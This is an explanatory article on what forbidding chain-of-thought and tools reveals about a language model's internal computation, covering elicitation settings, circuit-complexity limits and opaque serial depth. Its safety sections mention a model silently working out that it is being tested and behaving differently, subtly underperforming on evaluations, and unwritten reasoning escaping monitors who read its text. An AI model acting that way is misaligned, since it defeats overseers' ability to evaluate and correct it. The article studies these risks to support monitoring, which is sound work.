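# What forbidding chain-of-thought or tool use shows about a language model's internal computation

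## How does a language model produce an answer, and what can a tester restrict?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a hard question, it will often write intermediate steps before its answer, and many models can also call outside programs such as a calculator or a search engine. Testers sometimes forbid both, asking for the answer at once, and treat the score as a measure of what the network can compute internally.

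The measure matters most to people who supervise AI systems by reading their output. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) point out in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that such supervision assumes a model's reasoning appears in its text. A reader will miss any reasoning the model does without writing it down.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The first is a model's score on a particular restricted test. The second is its latent capability, the best it could do by internal computation alone under the most favourable test conditions, which may be much higher than that score. The third is what the model computes internally when it works without restrictions. This can differ from the other two because a model that is allowed to write may write out steps it could have done internally. Distinguishing the three requires some knowledge of how a model produces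 an answer.

### From a question to the next token

A tester might ask a language model, "What is 4827 times 3916?" The answer is 18902532. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, but models differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left (*IGC*, 2025), so 4827 becomes 482 followed by 7.

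The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 94 layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer performs two operations at every position in the text. An attention step gathers information from that position and earlier ones. A feed-forward step then transforms the result, and the updated vector goes to the next layer. The numbers computed in this process are called activations. Internal computation here means whatever happens in the activations and does not come out as text.

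After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers to these probabilities is called a forward pass. After the multiplication question, a model with single-digit tokens might give "1" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among "2", "The" and thousands of others (the figures are invented). Software then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws at random, after using a number called the temperature to make the probabilities more or less even. If it picks "1", it adds "1" to the end of the text, and a second forward pass gives probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*,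 a standard textbook, call this left-to-right or autoregressive language modelling.

The second pass can reuse earlier work because the software stores activations from the earlier positions, and the attention steps at the new position can read them. If the network has computed that 7 × 6 is 42 at the final 6 of 3916, that product is available when the network produces the first digit of the answer and still available when it produces the eighth.

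Information moves only upward through the layers, even when it passes from one position to a later one. At layer 40, a position can read earlier positions' outputs from layer 39, but not from any higher layer. So in a 94-layer network, a result that first appears in layer 80 can feed only the top fourteen layers of later positions. It can reach the lower layers only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass.

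### The same question answered three ways

A model that has to answer at once may still take several forward passes, one for each token of the answer. The answer 18902532 takes eight passes with single-digit tokens, but three with Llama's tokens (189, 025 and 32). According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a model with single-digit tokens only has to settle the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes, whereas a model with longer number tokens needs every digit of a token ready in the same pass.

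What has to happen inside those passes? *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out one method, which is school multiplication by columns. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them $x_i$ and $y_j$. The total $t_k$ of column $k$ is the carry $u_{k-1}$ from the column to its right plus every product of two digits whose positions add up to $k$:

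$$t_k = u_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} x_i y_j.$$

The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the answer, and any digits before it form the next carry, $u_k$. No carry enters the units column. In the example, the units column is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 4. The tens column is 7 × 1 + 2 × 6 + 4 = 23, which gives 3 and a carry of 2. The hundreds column is 113 + 2 = 115, which gives 5 and a carry of 11. The carries run from right to left, but the model writes the product from left to right. A rough estimate (4800 × 3900 is 18.72 million) is enough for the leading 18. The fifth digit, a 2 in the thousands column, depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products, and the network must have accounted for all ten, by this method or some other, before it writes that digit. The number of layers limits how much of this work a single pass can do.

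Now let the model write first. A chain of thought (CoT) is text in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and here it might read:

```
4827 × 3000 = 14481000
4827 × 900  = 4344300
4827 × 10   = 48270
4827 × 6    = 28962
Sum         = 18902532
```

Each line is easier than the whole problem. Once 14481000 is in the text, every later forward pass receives it as input at the bottom layer. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides the work more finely, into multiplying single digits, adding a carry, extracting the digit at a given place, and joining a digit to the left of a number. Some internal computation remains however finely the work is divided. In the version above, the model still has to compute 4827 × 900 without writing any intermediate steps. Writing out steps reduces the computation needed between written results and adds many more forward passes.

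In the third case the model has a tool, an outside program it can call by writing a request in an agreed format. With Python available it might write `print(4827 * 3916)`. Generation stops, and the surrounding software runs the line and adds the output to the text as further tokens. The model then continues the same reply, as Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes. The network only has to recognise that the question calls for a multiplication, write a correct line of code and copy eight digits. A tester who sees only "18902532" cannot tell which of the three routes produced it.

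### Reasoning models and their switches

Users of earlier models got a chain of thought by asking for one. Developers now also train reasoning models, which by default write a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic calls this "thinking", and OpenAI calls the tokens in it "reasoning tokens". OpenAI says in its developer documentation that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem.

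Testers cannot see most of this text. OpenAI's programming interface (API) reports the number of reasoning tokens but does not return the tokens themselves. Anthropic returns either a summary of the thinking or an empty field, never the original text. A model may therefore write hundreds of lines of working before giving a reply that is only a number, so a tester who wants an immediate answer has to turn the thinking off or at least confirm that none took place.

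Whether a tester can turn thinking off depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, does not think unless the request asks for it. Claude Haiku 5.5 thinks by default, but a request can turn thinking off except at the two highest effort levels. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a request tries to turn it off. OpenAI's models show the same change. The guide to GPT-5.6 lists "none" among the permitted levels of reasoning effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept that value. Open-weight models give testers more options. Together AI, which runs such models for customers, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as hybrids, which work with reasoning on or off.

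Effort levels, which run from "low" to "max" on many current models, influence how much the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the level is a signal to the model and not a strict budget, so even at a low level Claude still thinks when a problem is hard enough. Choosing the lowest level therefore doesn't reliably turn thinking off, especially on the difficult questions that testers tend to care about.

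### What a tester can set

The elicitation setting of a test is everything about the test except the model and the question. In a no-CoT setting, the model must answer without writing any steps first. Testers build this setting from several parts.

| Part of the setting | What it is | To get an immediate product |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text that tells the model how to reply | Ask for the number alone |
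| Few-shot prompt | Worked question-and-answer examples before the real question | Show multiplications with the product straight after each question |
| Prefill | Text that the tester places at the start of the model's reply, which the model must continue | Begin the reply with "Answer:" |
| Thinking mode and effort | The switches on reasoning models | Turn thinking off |
| Token limit | A cap on the length of the output | Leave room for eight digits and little else |
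| Tools | Programs the model may call | Offer none |
| Temperature and decoding | The rule for picking each token | Any value is compatible with the restriction |

Baherwani and colleagues combined most of these in a test on questions of this kind, each with two random 4-digit numbers. Their instruction for comparing models asked for an immediate answer in a fixed format and ended with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Their standard set-up put ten solved examples before each question. They disabled thinking and, where the API allowed it, prefilled "Answer:" so that the next token had to start the answer. They sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95, so at each step the software drew only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reached 95%.

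An outside tester could not repeat all of that on the newest commercial models. Anthropic rejects prefill on Claude 4.6 and later models, and the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. A tester of Claude Fable 5.2 can still set only the instructions, examples, effort level, token limit and choice of tools, and none of these guarantees an immediate answer.

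A token limit can also mislead testers, because on a reasoning model it usually covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit before it produces any visible text. If a tester sets a limit of twenty tokens but leaves reasoning on, an empty reply may mean only that the model was cut off while reasoning. A scoring program that marks this reply wrong hasn't tested whether the model can answer immediately.

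This is why a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking them, depends on the setting as well as the model, and the benchmark's name does not specify the setting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four widely used software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Only two of the libraries use a prompt that tells the model to think step by step. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. A model without built-in reasoning could write a chain of thought in one library and only a letter in another, and both results would be called its GPQA-Diamond score.

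*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to report the reasoning effort next to the result and to document the sampling parameters and the company that served the model. It leaves open whether every model should get the same prompt. Identical prompts suit a test of how well one prompt works across models. An evaluator measuring what a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to that model, since a poor result from an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of how the model would perform with a better one.

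## Why would forbidding written steps and tools isolate internal computation?

A tester who forbids written steps and tools is arguing by elimination. A model can work on a question in its activations or outside them, so closing off the outside should leave only the activations. The argument has three premises:

1. When a model writes a step or calls a tool, part of the work on the question moves outside the network.
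2. The restriction closes every route of this kind.
3. The restriction changes nothing else that affects whether the model answers correctly.

If all three hold, the score that remains reflects the model's internal computation.

Premise 1 is plainly true of tools but needs qualifying for written steps, because the network still computes each line and only the intermediate results move into the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through text, since a result from a high layer can return to the lower layers only as a token. Shorter chains can stay inside the network, and a model may write out steps it has already completed. Boppana and colleagues (2026), cited by Baherwani and colleagues, could decode a model's final answer from its activations far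 earlier in the chain of thought than a monitor could detect it from the text.

Premise 2 fails whenever a model writes out reasoning that the test forbids. This leakage can be very common. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to count before answering, it wrote out explicit reasoning in roughly 90% of its replies. Even without leakage, the premise doesn't quite hold if the answer is several tokens long, because the model can use the earlier tokens to compute the later ones.

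Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Telling a model to reply with only a number also changes the kind of text it has to produce, and it may perform poorly at that for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B for immediate answers to 4-digit multiplications. It scored 0% with no worked examples in the prompt and 90.6% with ten. Written steps were banned in both cases, so the ban alone cannot explain the 0% score.

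Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is fairly modest, because recalling a memorised answer also happens in the activations. So does taking a shortcut, which means reaching the right answer without the steps the test is meant to require.

### What the score could be a score of

"Internal computation" in that conclusion could mean the model's score in one setting, its latent capability, or what it does when it is allowed to write out steps. A hypothetical example shows how much these three can differ.

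Suppose a tester gives a model 100 multiplication problems and requires it to answer each one immediately, without written steps. The model gets 40 right. With ten worked examples in the prompt it gets 65 right, and under the best possible setting, which nobody has found, it would get 70. When the tester lifts the restriction, the model writes out partial products and gets 98 right. Suppose also that someone can inspect the network and finds that it had computed the whole product before writing the first line on only 10 of the 100 problems. On the other 90, it worked out the product one line at a time.

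The score in the original setting is 40 and the latent capability is 70. When the model is free to write, it computes 10 whole products internally, plus many smaller multiplications and additions. The comparison slightly understates how much the model computes when it writes, because a long written answer takes hundreds of forward passes. Together, these passes do more computation than an immediate answer does, but in smaller pieces.

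Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the prompt stated each problem five times, still with no written reasoning. The repeats added no new information, so the 45% score understated the model's latent capability, and there is no reason to think 51% was its limit. With 12,000 reasoning tokens it solved 90.6%, but that score doesn't measure how much of the work happened in the activations between written lines.

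### Why people want the measurement

Some testers want to compare models without tools or written steps. A model with a good search engine and a Python interpreter may outscore another model because its tools are better, so its score partly reflects the tools. In a closed-book test, testers remove the tools to find out what the model retained from training. Forbidding written steps as well stops a model from gaining accuracy by producing more text. Baherwani and colleagues describe accuracy without a chain of thought as a standard benchmark criterion.

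Cost is another reason to test a model without written steps. A model that can answer correctly without them is cheaper to run because it writes fewer tokens. A company choosing a model may need only the score from the setting in which it will use the model.

Unwritten reasoning concerns safety researchers because supervisors who read a model's text can miss it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the example that the model might silently work out that it was taking a safety test and behave accordingly. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete. It relies on the weaker claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it beyond what fits in a single forward pass. How reassuring that is depends on how much fits in a single pass and which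 harmful tasks need long chains of steps. Anthropic concedes that subtly underperforming on a test may not need long chains, and that it has no broad assessment of what models can do without extended thinking.

The same report describes computation that a test of immediate answers would miss. Anthropic believes that during its thinking, a model can use the extra forward passes to do some reasoning unrelated to the words it is writing. It expects this reasoning to be weak because it would be almost entirely parallel, with few steps building on earlier ones.

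New designs could change these expectations. A model's opaque serial depth, a term from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is the length of the longest computation it can do without a readable intermediate step. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies this measure to DiffusionGemma, which generates text by diffusion, repeatedly revising a draft. Its authors believe that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but they warn that future models that reason in their activations may not.

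A supervisor wants to know how much computation a model *could* do unseen and how much it *does* unseen while writing freely. The first question is about latent capability, whose upper limit matters most for safety. A score from one no-CoT setting doesn't answer either question.

### A worked case: measuring "reasoning leaps"

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, used the isolation argument to build a benchmark for what they call reasoning leaps, the inferences a model makes internally between one token and the next. To stop models from writing anything useful first, they had each model indicate its answer by the language it chose to respond in.

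In one test item, the model must do an unrelated task, such as explaining photosynthesis, in another language, say German, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. A reply that begins "Die Photosynthese" already gives the model's answer to the comparison, so any reasoning behind that choice has to happen before the reply starts.

Hagendorff and Fabi made 250 items in each of eight categories: arithmetic, causal, logical, moral, social, spatial, temporal and linguistic reasoning. They presented each item in two orders, for a total of 4,000 prompts. The correct language was always one of eight languages other than English. They tested 18 models at temperature 0, with a limit of ten output tokens, and used a program to identify the language of each reply. They left out reasoning models, in some cases because the model could have worked out the correct language in hidden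 written reasoning.

GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75% correct. Grok-2 scored 67.2% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 65.6%. The lowest scores were 21.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11.5% for Llama 4 Scout.

A model that chose at random between the two languages offered in each item would score about 50%. Llama 4 Scout scored far lower, most likely because it usually replied in the language of the prompt whatever the sums came to. Hagendorff and Fabi deliberately created this pull towards English. They modelled the benchmark on the Stroop test, in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they describe the pull as an additional "cognitive strain". Premise 3 is therefore false by design, because the score depends on both solving the problem and overriding a habit. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.2%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.4%. The newer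 model may be worse at internal reasoning, or it may only be more inclined to reply in English.

A model that always switched to the foreign language named in the item would score 100% without comparing any sums. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items on which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. They conclude that shortcuts are unlikely to be a major factor in the main results.

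This check is weak on its own, since a model that always answered in English would get all 800 right. The two tests together are more convincing. If a model ignored the problems and picked English at some fixed rate, its scores on the two tests would add up to about 100%. Hagendorff and Fabi give scores for 13 of the 18 models, which are enough to show that the average of all 18 on the main test is above 35%. The two averages therefore add up to more than 120%, so on the whole the models were responding to the content of the problems.

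It is less clear how the models did this. Hagendorff and Fabi also tested models on 500 additions with increasingly large numbers. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% accuracy and lost only 5.9% as the numbers grew, which they read as a sign of real capacity. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% and lost 9.9%, and they suspect it used a shortcut. They acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell when a model switches between the two.

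GPT-4.5's 75% was measured in one setting, with one prompt and a built-in distraction, so it probably underestimates the model's latent capability.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals. They distinguish competence, a system's underlying knowledge, from performance, which is how the system behaves when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction, and Firestone (2020) describes it in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

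Babies, for example, know something about gravity. When researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. They still drop their toys, perhaps because of poor motor control. Firestone calls this "competence without performance". He also describes "performance without competence", where similar behaviour comes from different underlying processes, as when a student cheats in an exam.

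Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and they argue that requiring a direct answer can hide it. They compare a model that must answer directly to a student who fails to solve a mathematics problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper.

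This is a problem for the isolation argument only if the tester is vague about which ability is being tested. A ban on writing is an obstacle to multiplying, so failure under the ban is poor evidence that a model can't multiply. But the ban is part of the task when the tester wants to know whether the model can multiply without writing. A model that succeeds only with written steps can multiply, but may not be able to do it without writing.

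Other obstacles can hide either ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could not reply in the format of a false-belief test, which asks what someone with outdated information will think or do. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers might still show the ability being tested, which a tester who marked only its replies would miss.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

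If a model finds an answer by internal computation alone, that sets a lower bound on its latent capability, but a wrong answer doesn't set an upper bound because a better setting might have produced the right one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests bound capability only from below. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers have no principled way to tell whether they are getting the best out of a model.

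*Just aware enough* (2026) describes an account by Harding and Sharadin (2024), on which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The success must not be a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers. For a no-CoT test to set a lower bound by this standard, the tester has to confirm that the model wrote no reasoning and called no tool, and has to use questions that shortcuts can't solve. The model must also beat guessing over many questions, since one correct answer could be luck. The resulting bound covers only questions like those in the test, and the test doesn't show whether the model does the same computation internally when it is free to write.

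Failure can still be evidence of a missing ability, but only after the tester has ruled out other explanations. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak even when raised among English speakers. This could be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude from this result that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

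A tester can treat a language model in the same way, giving worked examples in case the format is unfamiliar and trying a second or third prompt in case the first is badly worded. The tester can also confirm that the model solves easier questions of the same kind in the same setting. If the score on the hard questions stays near zero throughout, a missing ability becomes the most likely explanation, though not a certain one. Firestone allows that even Nim might eventually have succeeded on a more accommodating test.

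How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can draw out of a model. But an AI system acting on its own might use capabilities that no evaluator had found. A supervisor then needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which more testing of the same kind will not supply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the length of the chain of hidden steps that a model's architecture allows, without testing the model.

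## How much can a transformer compute before it writes a token?

A forward pass can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Each layer works on every position at once, and Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. If each calculation needs the result of the one before, a long enough chain needs more layers than the network has, however many positions there are. The length of the longest such chain in a computation is its serial depth.

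### Serial and parallel work

Suppose a network has to add eight numbers. Adding them one at a time takes seven additions in a row. Adding them in pairs gives four sums, then two, then one, so the seven additions take only three rounds.

A list of shuffles is harder. Lay five cards in a row, A B C D E, and follow these instructions:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second cards | B A C D E |
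| Swap the second and third cards | B C A D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B C A D |
| Swap the first and fifth cards | D B C A E |

Mathematicians call each instruction a permutation and say that following several in turn composes them. The order matters, because swapping the first two instructions changes the row they produce from B C A D E to C A B D E.

A model that writes down the row of cards after each instruction has only one easy step to do at a time. Without writing, it could still combine the instructions in pairs. The first two instructions together send the first card to third place and move the next two cards one place left. The last two together bring the fourth card to the front and move the first three one place right. Combining 1,024 instructions one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but combining them in pairs, then pairing the results, and so on takes ten rounds.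 Each doubling of the list adds another round, but a trained network can't add a layer to match.

Some lists don't need even these rounds. If every instruction just rotated the whole row by some number of places, only the total rotation would matter, and one wide counting operation could find it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a chain and a tree of pairs with a single wide operation, which works only when the answer depends on counts.

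### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Computer scientists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. In the three classes of problem that matter here, the circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the input length $n$, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

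| Class | Gates | Depth | Problems these circuits can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two $n$-bit numbers |
| $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Counting, sorting, multiplication, division |
| $\mathsf{NC}^1$ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows like $\log n$ | Composing $n$ shuffles of five cards |

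A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1, so it lets a circuit count. Attention can do something similar by averaging over all earlier positions, if the network stores its numbers precisely enough.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved earlier that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Their result assumes a fixed number of layers and about $\log n$ bits per number for an input of $n$ tokens. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues assume instead that the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, and prove a tighter limit, $\mathsf{AC}^0$. The two assumptions are close at practical lengths, since $\log_2 n$ is about 20 for a million tokens and real models usually calculate with 16 or 32 bits.

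Multiplication is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, even though the column method computes each carry from the one before. In binary addition, a carry enters a column exactly when some column further right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. A circuit can check this condition for every column at the same time. To multiply, it computes every digit product at once and then adds up the rows, using majority gates to count. So a fixed number of layers doesn't by itself prevent a transformer from multiplying long numbers without writing intermediate steps, although a particular model may have too few layers or may never have learned a suitable method.

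The five-card problem is probably too hard for $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit for it would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but a paper by He and colleagues still listed the question as open in September 2026. With four cards instead of five, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can compose any list of shuffles.

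These limits apply to circuits that must be right on every input. Testers usually care about average scores, and a model could fail on a few unusual lists while getting nearly all the others right. He and colleagues show that, if a slightly stronger version of the conjecture holds, this can't happen for the 60 shuffles of five cards that an even number of swaps can produce. On long random lists of these shuffles, no fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size could then beat the guessing rate of 1/60 by more than a negligible amount.

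The proof shows that a circuit that beat guessing on random lists could be used to solve every list, which would contradict the conjecture. Any list can be made completely random by inserting a random shuffle after each instruction and undoing it just before the next one. The insertions cancel out, except for those at the two ends, which are easy to reverse, so an answer for the new list gives an answer for the original. Because the new list is random, the circuit beats guessing on it. Repeating this with fresh shuffles gives many independent guesses, and comparing their frequencies reveals the right answer.

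An immediate answer may take several forward passes, as the eight digits of 18902532 do. He et al. show that this does not change the complexity class if the number of answer tokens is fixed. Eight passes through 94 layers are at most 752 consecutive layers, which is still a fixed number. An answer that gets longer with the problem is different, because its early tokens can act as written steps.

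### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in $\mathsf{L}$, which need about $\log n$ bits of working memory |
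| About $n$ | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

This method solves the five-card problem with about $n$ written tokens. A row of five cards has 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states, one for each order, can track the shuffles. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records the machine's current state. On the next pass, attention retrieves the next instruction from the input, and a feed-forward step looks up the new state. Each pass does the same small amount of work, however long the list is.

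They use a similar construction for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what the machine has just changed on its tape. Attention finds the latest change at the place the machine is now reading, so one written token is enough for one step of the machine. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer by running every pass in turn. Writing $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens, they prove

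$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. If $t(n)$ is a polynomial, both ends of the formula give $\mathsf{P}$.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with fixed precision. If a transformer's vectors grow slightly with the input, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can by writing $T$ tokens. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve any problem in $\mathsf{P/poly}$, a class that contains $\mathsf{P}$ and also allows a different circuit for each input length.

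The constructions use idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that an attention head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest, and they change the normalisation step so that a layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector. For the Turing machine, a position must also be able to read earlier positions but not itself. Their upper limits hold with or without these changes, and apply to every trained transformer. The constructions prove that some transformer can solve a problem, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they don't show that training would find it, so a given model may not be able to solve the problem.

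### Counting the operations in a particular model

Circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a tester has a particular model with a fixed number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations. Counting layers would be ambiguous, because normalisation, for instance, might count as a layer, and an attention step does more than a single matrix multiplication.

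Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. For a network that has $S$ parameters and computes the function $f_\theta$, the depth is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size } \mathrm{poly}(S)} \; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

It is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The size limit excludes circuits that just store the answer to every possible input.

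*Opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth between one point in the computation that a person could read and the next. Someone has to decide which points count as readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and the tokens the model writes, so the count starts again whenever the model writes a token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

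- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU. The depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time, adds them in two rounds of pairs, and applies the ReLU. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which has depth 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

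A transformer is a much larger version of the same calculation. Suppose it has $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens. Summing over a vector takes about $\log_2 D$ rounds, and summing over the text in an attention step takes about $\log_2 T$. The opaque serial depth is therefore at most $O(L(\log T + \log D))$, where the $O$ means "up to a constant factor". This bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but only slowly with the length of the text.

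They also worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Most of the 4,490 operations are rounds of addition inside large sums, and a single layer of the 1B model can account for 169 of them, so the figure is not a count of reasoning steps. The true depth may also be much lower, but finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable.

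### Which steps count as readable?

The result depends on which points someone marks as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard that developers can apply before they train a model. A point in the computation counts as an interpretable bottleneck, a step that a person could in principle read, if it meets three conditions:

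- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there during pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text. Code and images count as well as prose.
- Its outputs there are only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few special markers with a fixed meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

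This standard is deliberately permissive. If later training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will stay. A low depth on their measure means that long chains of steps have to pass through text, but it doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will understand it.

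Sheffield and colleagues also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do what took several in the earlier calculation. This greatly reduces the calculated depth. Their figures for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B add up to 1,922, compared with 4,442 for the same layers using the figures from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A depth figure therefore means very little without the method used to calculate it. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated by the same method.

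Across open-weight models, they found that depth correlates strongly with the number of layers. Their approximate formula for a standard transformer shows why. With $L$, $D$ and $T$ as before, and both logarithms rounded up to whole numbers, it is

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(17 + \log_2 T + 4\log_2 D).$$

For 94 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of $2^{20}$ tokens (about a million), this gives 94 × (17 + 20 + 48) = 7,990. Cutting the text to a single token would only reduce the total to 6,110.

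Two recent models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have far more depth per layer than the rest. Sheffield and colleagues think this is a real but moderate concern for Kimi K3, which replaces some of the usual attention with a recurrent design. They attribute DeepSeek V4 Pro's result to a flaw in their definition of depth, which gives full weight to a long series of very small calculations.

Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and none that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. Less is known about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

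### Why filler tokens add room but not layers

A tester can put filler tokens, such as a hundred dots, between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information about the question, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can read the results through attention. In a multiplication, for instance, the network could in principle compute different partial products at different dots.

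The dots don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, though. Results still move only upward through the layers, so after a hundred dots the longest path goes through each layer only once. When the network writes out a partial product, that result re-enters at the bottom layer. The tester's dots can't carry a result back this way because they are the same whatever the network has computed.

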